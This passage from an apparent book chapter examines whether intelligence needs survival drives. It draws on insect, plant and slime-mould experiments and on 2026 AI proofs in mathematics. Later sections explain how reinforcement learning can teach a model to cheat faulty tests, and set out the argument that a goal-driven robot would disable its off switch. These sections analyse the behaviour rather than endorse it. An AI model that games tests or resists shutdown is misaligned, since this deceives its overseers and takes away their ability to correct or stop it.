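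In more recent experiments, other states also affect what bees choose. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a review from November 2025, describes bees that respond more favourably to an ambiguous signal after an unexpected treat, an effect that depends on dopamine. *Shared feelings?*, a commentary from February 2026, discusses a version of this experiment by Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues, with 48 bees in each group. The bees learned, for example, that a blue maze had strong sugar water on the right and a green maze had weak sugar water on the left. In a maze of an in-between colour, bees that had just had a treat were more likely than others to try the strong-sugar side. The bees had to pick a side, so a general burst of energy from the treat does not explain the result.

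Some critics say that such bees are merely more motivated. But according to the 2025 review, motivation is also a mental state, and an emotion-like bias is the likelier explanation. For the question about intelligence, the direction of the effect matters more than whether it is called motivation or emotion. A sip of sugar makes a bee slightly less hungry, so if need alone set the value of food, the sip should not have made the bees more inclined to bet on the better sugar.

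Flexibility may not simply depend on having to find food for others. *Male bumblebees (Bombus terrestris) are more active and behaviourally flexible than workers* (Chow, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports greater flexibility in males, which do not forage for the colony. But males still have to feed themselves and find mates, so they have plenty of drives of their own.

### What insects cannot settle

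Bees have drives and learn flexibly, but this doesn't show that the drives cause the flexible learning. Testing that would require comparing bees with insects that have no drives, and none exist because they would starve.

Insects are not a case independent of mammals either. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* (Lin, Senapati and Tsao, 2019) lists several hunger signals that flies and mammals appear to share. One fly hormone corresponds to glucagon, which releases stored energy, and another signal corresponds to neuropeptide Y, which makes mammals hungry. A third works like leptin, which mammals' fat tissue releases to signal that the body has enough energy stored. In flies that lack the gene for this third signal, human leptin fully makes up for the loss. Insects and mammals probably inherited much of this signalling from a common ancestor, and perhaps the beginnings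 of a wanting system too. Insects, like birds and octopuses, may therefore have evolved their intelligence separately from mammals while still sharing drives inherited from a common ancestor.

Experimenters can learn more by changing the strength of a drive in one kind of animal. Carvalho da Silva and colleagues describe bees that had to learn to tell a yellow target from a blue one in a small maze. Partly fed bees showed little motivation to learn. Similar bees treated with a hunger peptide called sNPF also had food in their crops, but they learned and remembered the colours better than starved bees did. The treated bees resemble the mice that drank without being short of water, but in the bees the artificial drive also improved learning.

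Starved flies can learn that a smell goes with sugar, but they later act on that memory only if they are hungry. If experimenters stimulate the neurons that release neuropeptide F, a hunger signal, fed flies act on the memory too. Flies that lack the receptor for this signal don't act on the memory even when they are starving. The fed flies therefore had the memory but didn't use it, much as the mice without dopamine knew where the food was.

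Drives do affect cognition in insects, and the evidence for this is more than coincidence. But it concerns only how much an animal learns from a reward, or whether it uses what it knows. Sugar is a poor reward for a bee that has just eaten, and sNPF may only have made the sugar worth learning about. A different reward might have given a different result, and the bees in the coloured chambers seem to have learned without any food reward.

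Removing the drives altogether would be a stronger test, but the fly experiments show how hard that would be. When Weaver and colleagues silenced one circuit, a day without food restored the behaviour through another. A researcher who silenced every such circuit might be left with a fly that did nothing, and could not easily tell whether the fly had lost its intelligence or only its motivation to move.

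Motivation does not require a large brain or one built like a mammal's. Flies have no cortex or hypothalamus, yet they forage, tolerate bitter food when they are hungry enough, and treat a need for protein differently from a taste for sugar. The dopamine cluster that Weaver and colleagues silenced has only about 130 neurons. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build drives into a machine, since the mechanism does not have to be large.

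It also suggests that drives alone do not produce much intelligence. The bumblebees that kept pushing at the blocked red tab had a strong appetite for the sugar behind it, but they did not discover that they had to move the blue tab first. More hunger would probably have made them push harder or more often at the red one. The five observers that learned to move the blue tab first had the same appetite, but they also had another bee to follow.

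## What plants and slime moulds show about needs without brains

Unlike insects, plants and slime moulds have needs but no nervous system, so they can show what needs do without a brain. A pea plant dies without light, water or nitrogen, just as a bee dies without food. If the effort to stay alive were enough to produce intelligence, plants should have a good deal of it. Some researchers think they do, while others see only growth and chemistry.

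### Leaves that stop folding

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves within seconds when something knocks it. Folding probably protects the leaves from grazing animals, but the plant photosynthesises up to 40 per cent less while its leaves are folded.

In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested whether *Mimosa pudica* would stop folding its leaves in response to a harmless drop. They let potted plants slide down a rail and fall 15 centimetres onto foam. At first, all the leaves folded. Fifty-six plants, half in dim light and half in brighter light, went through seven rounds of 60 drops in a day. Leaves began to reopen after four to six drops, and later in the day they stopped folding altogether. This weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus is called *habituation*, and many researchers consider it the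 simplest form of learning. Plants in dim light habituated faster. Six days later, they still showed the full effect, while the effect in plants kept in brighter light had declined by 23 per cent. Some plants still showed it after 28 days.

Robert Biegler objected that the plants might have been exhausted. In *Plants learn and remember* (2017), Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied that the leaves folded completely when the experimenters shook the plants after the last round. The leaves stayed open when the drops resumed ten minutes later. A shake might be a stronger stimulus than a drop and so work even on a tired plant. But *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021) describes wild plants in Costa Rica that habituated to very light touches but not to simulated leaf damage. Since repeated folding did not wear those plants out, learning is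 the better explanation.

The effect of dim light looks a little like hunger. A plant short of energy is quicker to give up a defence that leaves it with less energy, much as a hungry animal takes more risks to feed. However, the experimenters varied the light and not the plant's energy reserves, so they can't tell whether a shortage of energy or the light itself caused the effect.

In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave sensitive plants two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark hours before light was due than before a day without light. Vishton and Bartosh then changed the length of the days, and argue that the movements depended on the number of light periods rather than the time that had passed. That would be more than habituation, but other laboratories still need to repeat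 the experiment.

### Touches, nutrients and thresholds

The Venus flytrap grows in poor soil and gets nutrients from insects. When an insect touches one of the trap's trigger hairs, an electrical pulse spreads through the trap, and two pulses within about 20 seconds close it. Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues (2016), in *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials*, recorded about 63 pulses in the first hour after a trap caught a cricket. They then imitated a struggling insect by touching the hairs up to 60 times, and measured gene activity four hours after the first touch. Two touches switched on the plant's response to jasmonic acid, a touch hormone. It took about five to raise the activity of genes for digestive enzymes. Five to 60 touches also raised the activity of the gene for a sodium channel up to 60-fold. This channel absorbs salt from the prey. A drug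 that blocked the hormone's action prevented these responses, even after 60 touches.

The flytrap therefore doesn't waste enzymes on something that fell in and lay still. Böhm and colleagues say the plant counts touches, but it could do this without anything like a number. *Biological computation*, which compares the flytrap to the heart, describes an electrical charge that builds up with each touch until it passes a threshold, much as a bucket under a dripping tap overflows after a certain number of drips. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* reports that one touch is sometimes enough, and Bergstrom and Helfrich (2026), in *Thermal petiole wounding triggers trap closure in Dionaea muscipula*, closed traps by burning the leaf stalk with a soldering iron.

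An experiment on pea roots involves need more directly. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016) describes how Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level was constant in one pot and varied in the other. They based their prediction on theories of how people and animals respond to risk. For example, a stranded person who needs $900 to get home should toss a coin for $1,000 rather than take $800, because the toss pays less on average but is the only way home. Similarly, a plant that cannot thrive on the average level should do better with the variable pot, and a plant with plenty should do better with the constant one. As predicted, the peas grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the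 constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher.

Such a pattern need not involve any response to risk as such. Suppose that the growth of roots in a pot depends only on the current level of nutrients there, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off:

| Nutrient level | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root growth | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

At an average nutrient level of 2, a constant pot gives growth of 1, while a pot that alternates between 0 and 4 gives average growth of 2. At an average level of 8, the constant pot gives 9 and a pot that alternates between 6 and 10 gives 8.5. Roots would therefore grow more in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and more in the constant pot when they are plentiful. This would look like sensitivity to risk, although each root responded only to the soil around it. The experimenters think effects of this general kind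 may explain some of their results. Kacelnik also said they did not consider plants intelligent in the way people and animals are.

### A single cell that forages

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which is neither a plant nor an animal, spends its feeding stage as a single cell with many nuclei. The cell is large enough to see and creeps over the forest floor as a network of tubes. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, it forages by spreading out, then withdrawing from places without food and widening the tubes that carry nutrients. It also secretes a substance that may keep it from exploring the same ground twice.

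In 2010 Audrey Dussutour and her colleagues offered slime moulds foods with different proportions of protein and carbohydrate. The cells spread over the foods in a way that gave them about two parts protein to one part carbohydrate, the mixture they did best on. The slime moulds maintained homeostasis through their behaviour, without a brain to register what they lacked.

Slime moulds also habituate. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment by Boisseau and colleagues in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. They were reluctant to cross when the jelly contained bitter quinine, but became less so over five days of daily crossings. Other slime moulds habituated to caffeine in the same way. Cells used to one substance still avoided the other, which rules out general fatigue. Habituation persisted when a trained cell fused with another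 cell of the same clone. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* reports the same habituation to quinine after four days, so the finding has been replicated at least once. The mechanism is less clear, but the cell may absorb and retain the quinine, and the shape of its tube network also seems to matter.

The more spectacular results need careful interpretation. *Remarkable problem-solving ability of unicellular amoeboid organism and its mechanism* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports that a slime mould found fairly short round trips through a set of cities, a famously hard problem. Four cities allow three different round trips and eight allow 2,520, yet the time the cell took grew only in proportion to the number of cities. But the experimenters had already decided what was relevant to the problem, and had arranged lights so that the slime mould would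 settle into a good route by avoiding them.

### Whether peas learn by association

In *associative learning*, an animal comes to respond to one event as a sign of another, as when Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had come before food. Most accounts of animal intelligence treat this as an important step beyond habituation, so *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) attracted attention when it reported associative learning in peas.

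Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew into one arm for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour, always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for others. The experimenters kept changing the sides, so that only the fan indicated where the light would appear. On the fourth day, when the seedlings had nearly reached the fork, 26 got the fan without the light and 19 got neither. The experimenters placed the fan to signal light in the arm that had not been lit last.

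All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last shone. Of the 26 exposed to the fan, 17 grew into the other arm, where the fan predicted light. The difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the fan could have had this effect in two ways. The seedlings might have learned what it predicted, or the moving air might have disrupted their growth towards the remembered light and left their direction to chance. By chance, 17 or more of the 26 seedlings would have grown towards where the fan predicted light about one time in twelve. In a second experiment, 11 of 18 seedlings trained in their normal daytime did so, and chance would produce the combined result, 28 of 44 or better, about one time in twenty. So there is strong evidence that the fan affected the seedlings, but much weaker evidence that they learned what it predicted. In an earlier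 test with lights in both arms, the fan had no effect on direction. This shows that the fan didn't attract or repel seedlings, but it could still have disrupted their response to a single light.

The second experiment also trained seedlings at other points in their daily cycle. Only 20 per cent of those trained during their biological night followed the fan. Gagliano and her colleagues suggest that metabolic demands regulate the learning, which would connect it to the plant's needs. But undisturbed seedlings in the shifted groups did not reliably grow towards the last light either, so the light may have had less effect on them.

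Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with 103 seedlings that got the fan on the last day and 100 that did not. An observer who took no other part in the experiment scored the plants. The fan made no significant difference, whether it had been on the same side as the light or the opposite one. But the seedlings that got no fan on the last day also behaved differently from Gagliano's, with only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been. Markel used a different variety of pea, because the original was unavailable, and had to discard about 40 per cent of the plants for growing too fast or too slowly.

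The original team replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) that Markel had not tested learning. Conditioning needs a stimulus that reliably produces a response, as food makes a dog salivate, and his peas had not responded reliably to light. They suspected that stray light had reached his seedlings, because his mazes stood close together in a small cabinet, whereas theirs had been about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

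Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, agreed that the weak response to light had made learning harder to detect. But he found Gagliano's original result surprising. Most experiments on growth towards light use at least three hours of light from one side. In Gagliano's, a single hour of light, mostly from above, had determined the direction of every undisturbed seedling many hours later, even though earlier sessions had lit the other arm. Markel also argued, from images of the two set-ups, that most of the apparent difference in background light came from the cameras, but he did not claim to have ruled out learning.

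Gagliano's team is right that Markel's experiment cannot show that peas don't learn, just as offering dogs food they don't want could not show that dogs don't learn. But the team still has the burden of proof, and nobody has yet reproduced its result. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, a record of replications stored in August 2026, lists only Markel's. The laboratory of Paco Calvo, a philosopher sympathetic to plant cognition, has also tried to repeat the experiment. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that any attempt has to solve, from germinating the seeds to designing the apparatus.

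Newer claims involve other species. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, from 2025, reports that after a single session combining ultrasound with drought, one stimulus could produce the gene activity that normally follows the other. This result concerns gene activity, not behaviour, so it cannot substitute for a replication in peas. Older claims are a reason for caution. According to *Debunking a myth*, a 2020 paper by Jon Mallatt, Lincoln Taiz and others, a review of experiments mostly from the 1960s found some positive results, but none that anyone had replicated.

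### Cognition or evolved responses

Much of the argument about plant intelligence would continue even if everyone agreed about the peas, because people define intelligence differently. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas defines it as "adaptively-variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual", and defends this definition again in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026). Habituation alone would satisfy it. In *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* he takes the plant's goal to be fitness, measured roughly by its number of seeds, so a plant that copes better with competition and stress is more intelligent. This has the same problem as Bruiger's equation of intelligence with survival, since a weed would count as highly intelligent just for reproducing successfully.

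Calvo and his fellow philosopher Miguel Segundo-Ortin rely more on plants' behaviour. They argue that it can be flexible, anticipatory and goal-directed, which makes it reasonable to speak of cognition. *Motor cognition in plants* goes further and calls the movements of climbing peas "intentional". It defines a goal-directed action as one driven by the expectation that it will bring about a desired outcome.

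Taiz and his colleagues see evolved physiological responses instead. According to *Plant emotion revisited*, they hold that all organisms show goal-directed behaviour, which evolution explains without consciousness. A pea growing towards the light has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does. The two sides disagree less about goals than about whether a plant also has something like an expectation of the light. The fan experiment mattered because it might have provided evidence of such an expectation.

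Rosciglione (2026) proposes a middle position in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*. She would attribute minimal, unconscious cognition to an organism only if it combines several signals according to context, selects flexibly among responses, uses information after the stimulus has gone, and adjusts as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus and response cannot describe. She concludes that plants regulate themselves in a distributed and adaptive way, but are not intelligent in the sense of solving problems consciously or deliberately. This seems about right. The sensitive plant, for example, clearly retains information but has few responses to select among.

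Many people's views on plant intelligence may not depend much on the evidence. In a survey described in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, 64 per cent of respondents gave the same opinion on every example of plant behaviour, and only two people told the true examples of plant intelligence from the false ones.

### Two opposite arguments from the same plants

If plants are intelligent, then intelligence doesn't require a brain or, as far as anyone can tell, feelings such as hunger. That would count against the view that intelligence must develop from felt drives. But it would not show that intelligence can exist without survival needs, because plants have those. Maturana and Varela, who described living itself as a process of cognition, could cite intelligent plants as support for their view.

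If plants are not intelligent, they show that having needs is not enough for intelligence. A plant produces itself and has adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, though it cannot move away from a bad spot. Plants have been under pressure to survive for hundreds of millions of years, but the best-supported example of learning in any of them is that a mimosa stops folding its leaves after being dropped repeatedly.

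This second argument is stronger because it doesn't really depend on whether we call plants intelligent. Trewavas's definition is about adapting to the problems of a plant's own life. Plants and slime moulds have survival needs, but none has anything close to general intelligence, so those needs are not sufficient for it. Something else must explain why crows and people have so much more general intelligence than oaks.

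Movement may explain why animals are more intelligent than plants. A moving animal meets new situations every few minutes and has to respond quickly, while a plant can deal with most of its problems by growing or making chemicals. If so, the kind of problem an organism faces matters more than the fact that it might die. A machine that engineers made vulnerable in the hope of making it intelligent might therefore be no more intelligent than a plant.

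None of this refutes the survival view, which holds that needs are necessary for intelligence, not sufficient. Fire likewise requires oxygen, even though most oxygen isn't burning. Plants and slime moulds also can't settle whether needs are necessary, because they all have needs, as all animals do.

### Where regulation becomes a drive

A defender of the survival view might reply that plants have needs but lack the drives that intelligence requires. Whether this reply works depends on where regulation ends and a drive begins. The difference is fairly clear in a mouse that is short of water, because its kidneys regulate the water in its body and thirst is the drive that makes it look for more. In a plant, growing roots towards damp soil is both part of how it regulates its water and the closest thing it has to seeking water.

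If every process that serves a need counts as a drive, then grass has drives, and saying that intelligence requires drives amounts to saying that it requires life. If a drive must be a state of the whole organism that changes how it responds to many different things, it is unclear whether plants have drives. The sensitive plant habituates faster in dim light, which may indicate such a state. Evidence from the Venus flytrap is weaker. *The Venus flytrap attracts insects by the release of volatile organic compounds* reports that feeding the plants insects changed their scent but not how strongly they attracted fruit flies.

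Berridge's rats valued a signal they had already learned differently once they were depleted of salt, which suggests a better test for peas. An experimenter could train pea seedlings with the fan and the light, then give half of them plenty of light before the final day. If only the light-starved seedlings grew towards the fan, peas would have something much like a drive. Researchers would first need to get peas to follow the fan reliably.

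## What current AI systems show

A pea seedling kept in the dark lacks something it needs, whether or not it has a drive. A language model uses electricity, like any computer, but it has no store of energy to refill and no internal condition it must keep within limits. The last of the several-routes arguments offered such models as a counterexample. If they are intelligent and have no biological drives, then intelligence does not require them. Both premises need checking, but events in 2026 have made it much easier to defend the claim that the models are intelligent.

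### Mathematics without anything to lose

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid can produce many such pairs. From a point well inside a grid with whole-number coordinates, 12 other points lie exactly 5 units away, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1. By choosing distances whose squares have as many such sums as possible, Erdős got slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+e), where e shrinks towards zero as n grows.

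In May 2026 a model at OpenAI proved him wrong. It replaced the grid with points from more elaborate number systems, and found arrangements of more and more points in which e never falls below a fixed positive value. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that e can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), this was a general-purpose model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, notes that nobody intervened once the model had the problem.

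Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, explains why people had missed the answer. To find it, a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth the effort, and know the relevant parts of a distant field. Bloom credits the model with wide technical knowledge and "superhuman levels of patience". Gowers adds that a model has much less need than a person to use its time carefully. Man and Damasio expected machines to think better once they had something to lose. On this problem, having nothing to lose may have helped, because a mathematician who follows a bad idea can lose years of a career, and the model did not face that risk.

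Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggests judging the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and he guesses that the expert would not need many more, which would make the proof easier than the problem's reputation suggested. But he bet that models would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away like this.

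Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices, takes about n³ multiplications by the school method. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and later researchers reached about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, which means that for large n, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. Several mathematicians soon proved the same result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

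In November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no algorithm can do better than 9/4, and said it had also put the result into a form that a computer can check. Nobody could get this result by trial and error, because it covers every possible algorithm. The proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and shows that one could then use it to compress certain networks below their minimum possible size.

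*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month, using the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs confirmed that it proves the right statement.

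With the Riemann hypothesis, it is harder to separate the model's contribution from the person's. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he found the proof "working with Claude". According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards the full problem, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The unit distance proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

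AI agents also often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Translating a proof into Lean is a kind of programming. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates very roughly that people would need 132,800 hours to translate a 166-page paper by OpenAI, which is more than sixty years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, people would still need more than 13,000 hours.

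Systems with these abilities seem to have some intelligence in McCarthy's sense, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Nobody told the model which parts of mathematics were relevant to Erdős's problem, and the useful part lay in algebraic number theory, where few people who study distances in the plane would have looked for long. Jaeger could reply that a mathematical problem is a small world, because its statement settles what counts as a solution. But the model still worked out what was relevant without a list, at least within mathematics, and Jaeger thought only living things could do that.

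### How reward in training relates to a model's goals

The claim that the models have no drives needs more care, because developers train them with something called reward.

Pretraining gives little reason to expect a drive to survive, because it adjusts a model to predict text more accurately, regardless of whether the model will continue to exist. The engineer Eric Drexler makes a broader version of this point in *The Resource Frame* (2026). Evolution acted for billions of years on whole organisms that had to survive long enough to reproduce, whereas AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods according to how well the results perform. Switching a model off for a month or running a thousand copies of it doesn't affect how well it does its work.

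Reinforcement learning looks more like feeding an animal, but the resemblance is misleading. Suppose a model in training gets a programming problem whose tests are faulty. Nine times in ten it writes an honest solution, which passes the tests half the time. Otherwise it writes code that fools the tests, which always passes. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

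A common method compares each attempt with the average score, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. A trick always scores 0.45 above the average. An honest solution scores 0.45 above it when it passes and 0.55 below it when it fails. Honest solutions pass half the time, so they score 0.05 below the average overall, and the model writes more and more tricks as training continues.

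The training program makes all the comparisons. The model doesn't receive the reward as a rat receives food, and it need not represent the reward at all. The reward usually stops when training ends, but the model keeps behaving in the ways that training made likely.

The reward alone does not determine what goal, if any, the finished model learns. The model might try to pass tests, try to please whoever runs them, or simply have a habit of using certain tricks when an ordinary solution looks difficult. All of these could produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution similarly selected squirrels for leaving descendants and produced squirrels that want nuts. Drexler notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

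A model could still come to seek reward. Developers train models on a huge variety of tasks, graded in many ways, and a model that worked out what each grader rewarded would do well on all of them. Karpathy expects something like this, writing that models try to guess the task in order to collect its reward.

Frequent cheating would suggest that an agent is seeking a high score, but it could have other causes. The agent may have learned particular tricks in training, as in the programming example, and now use them wherever a task looks similar. Or it may be bad at telling a clever shortcut from a forbidden one.

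An agent that rarely cheats is no easier to interpret, since it might follow the rules because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers could learn more by taking an agent that does cheat and convincing it that nobody will score the run. An agent that cares about the score would then have no reason to cheat, while one that cheats out of habit would probably continue.

We would learn more from comparing several models than from testing one. If reinforcement learning reliably produced a craving for scores, every model trained heavily with it should cheat a lot. If some of those models hardly cheated, score-seeking would look more like something training can produce or suppress than an unavoidable result of it.

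Even a model that sought scores would not have a drive like hunger, for the same reasons that a tendency to please isn't one. Failing ten tasks in separate conversations would not make it more eager to pass the eleventh. Score-seeking would be a goal unrelated to staying alive.

Language models therefore count against the survival view, but they don't refute the goal view. Sutton denies that predicting the next token is a real goal, and he may be right. But when a model is working on Erdős's problem, the best way to anticipate what it will do is to assume it is trying to settle the problem. That is enough for the model to have a goal under the test Sutton took from Dennett, at least until it finishes.

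### Replies on behalf of the survival view

The most common reply is that the models' intelligence comes from people who had drives. The unit distance proof partly supports this. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work by human mathematicians, and the model probably could not have found the proof without that work.

But human mathematicians borrow in the same way, and we don't usually credit a student's intelligence to the people who wrote her textbooks. The model also contradicted most of its sources, since most people who wrote about the conjecture believed it. And reinforcement learning adds material that no person wrote, because the model learns from its own attempts, which can be checked automatically. The reply therefore explains where the knowledge first came from, but it doesn't show that the learner needs biological drives.

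A stronger form of the reply is that the models have copied the drives along with the knowledge. Drexler partly agrees, writing that models learn from people who value their own survival and pursue power, and can act in similar ways when the context calls for it. He thinks such patterns differ from an organism's drives because they depend on context and developers can change them. This seems right, though incomplete. A model can write a starving man's diary and then a cheerful recipe without the hunger in the diary affecting the recipe, a switch that a starving man could not make so easily.

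The human motives expressed in training text may still help a model to reason, perhaps by teaching it to persist or to notice what matters. Researchers could test this by training one model on ordinary text and another on mathematics and scientific data that contain as little human motivation as possible. If the second model solved new mathematics problems equally well, the motives in ordinary text would have contributed nothing to that ability. If it did much worse, the cause might instead be its less varied training text, so the experiment would need to control carefully for variety.

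Another reply is that the models mostly act when someone prompts them. OpenAI says that people choose the problems that matter. But patients with auto-activation deficit, who can reason when asked but rarely start anything, show that an ability can survive without the initiative to use it, and the same reasoning applies to the models. A prompt that states Erdős's problem in a few sentences gives the model a goal, but the model still has to find the proof. Drexler calls acting on request in this way "responsive agency" and thinks it can continue however capable the systems become.

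Defenders of the survival view could argue that intelligence includes choosing what to work on, which may be the hardest part. This is a fair point, since a mathematician with good taste in problems is more valuable than one without it. But that taste depends on knowing which questions are likely to lead to others. It is hard to see how a fear of death would supply that knowledge, though a person may need ambition or curiosity to use it.

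The models also learn little after training, as Sutton complains. This limits them, but a model can partly make up for it by keeping notes. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, all based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. After each of 15 rounds of exploration, the system passed on partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. It ended with a 22-page draft containing the central idea of OpenAI's proof, which it had reached independently.

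The underlying model did not have to change during those rounds, yet the system as a whole ended with far more information about the problem than it started with. Notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning, such as acquiring a new skill by practice. Drexler describes another possibility, in which many copies of a system pool their experience and all receive the same update. He also thinks the definition of intelligence should not require a system to both perform well and keep learning, since this would exclude a trained model whose parameters no longer change.

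Even if general intelligence requires continual learning, it does not follow that it requires mortality. A mouse killed by a hawk learns nothing from the experience, and its death affects the species' evolution only by leaving one fewer mouse to reproduce. By contrast, when a model fails in training, the training procedure can calculate how to adjust each of the model's parameters to make that failure slightly less likely. Drexler makes the same distinction, noting that failed organisms contribute nothing except their absence, while even useless intermediate versions of a model carry information forward.

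The survival view is strongest on open-ended tasks, whose results are hard to check. AI models have had their most striking successes in mathematics, where, as OpenAI notes, the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as expecting the methods behind these successes to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". It is unclear how much those methods will help with other tasks.

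An animal's life is an open-ended task that tests its judgement without anyone having to design the test, because an animal that judges badly enough dies. Models may lack general judgement because nothing like this has ever tested them.

However, most of what people mean by judgement has little effect on whether they survive. A historian can misunderstand the causes of a war, or a composer can write a dull symphony, without being in any danger. People get better at such work by studying good examples, arguing with colleagues, and noticing their mistakes. If models are worse at it, this is most likely because developers have no reliable way to score the results, and so have little to train them with. We would expect this if the goal view is right that a learner needs some standard for telling better outcomes from worse ones.

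Open-ended work could still provide evidence for the survival view. Suppose developers found good ways to judge such work, trained models with them, and saw little improvement. If otherwise similar machines with vulnerable bodies then did much better, it would be reasonable to conclude that the vulnerability mattered, but nobody has obtained such a result.

### Why a machine with a goal might protect itself

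A machine may act to preserve itself even if nobody gave it a drive to survive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't bring the coffee if it has been destroyed or switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both.

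The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the robot has a 95 per cent chance of bringing the coffee if it stays on, but there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chances of success are

leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665

disable the switch: 0.95

A robot whose only goal was to deliver coffee would disable its off switch if it could do so without any drawback. This self-preservation is instrumental, so the robot would just as readily let itself be destroyed if that made the coffee more likely to arrive.

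The argument that a machine would resist shutdown applies only if the machine acts on a goal that shutdown would frustrate, understands this, and has some way to prevent it. Nothing else the machine values can outweigh the benefit of preventing it. Drexler accepts the argument where these conditions hold, but complains that people often drop them and apply the conclusion to any sufficiently intelligent system. A system that answers a question and then stops, for example, has no remaining goal that shutdown would frustrate.

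An essay published by Human Progress goes further and calls the whole argument a projection of our own evolved nature onto machines. It points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. This is true, but it is limited evidence, because a chess program can choose only among moves on the board and has no information about being switched off. An AI agent that reads email and runs programs may have a good deal of information about how people could shut it down, and may be able to interfere.

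LeCun's denial depends partly on how machines are designed. His essay with Zador did not discuss machines that protect themselves as a means to another goal, but he addressed them in a 2019 online debate with Russell. He replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee would stop protecting itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would be foolish to leave safeguards out of its objective. Human Progress suggests one such safeguard, a rule that cuts the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

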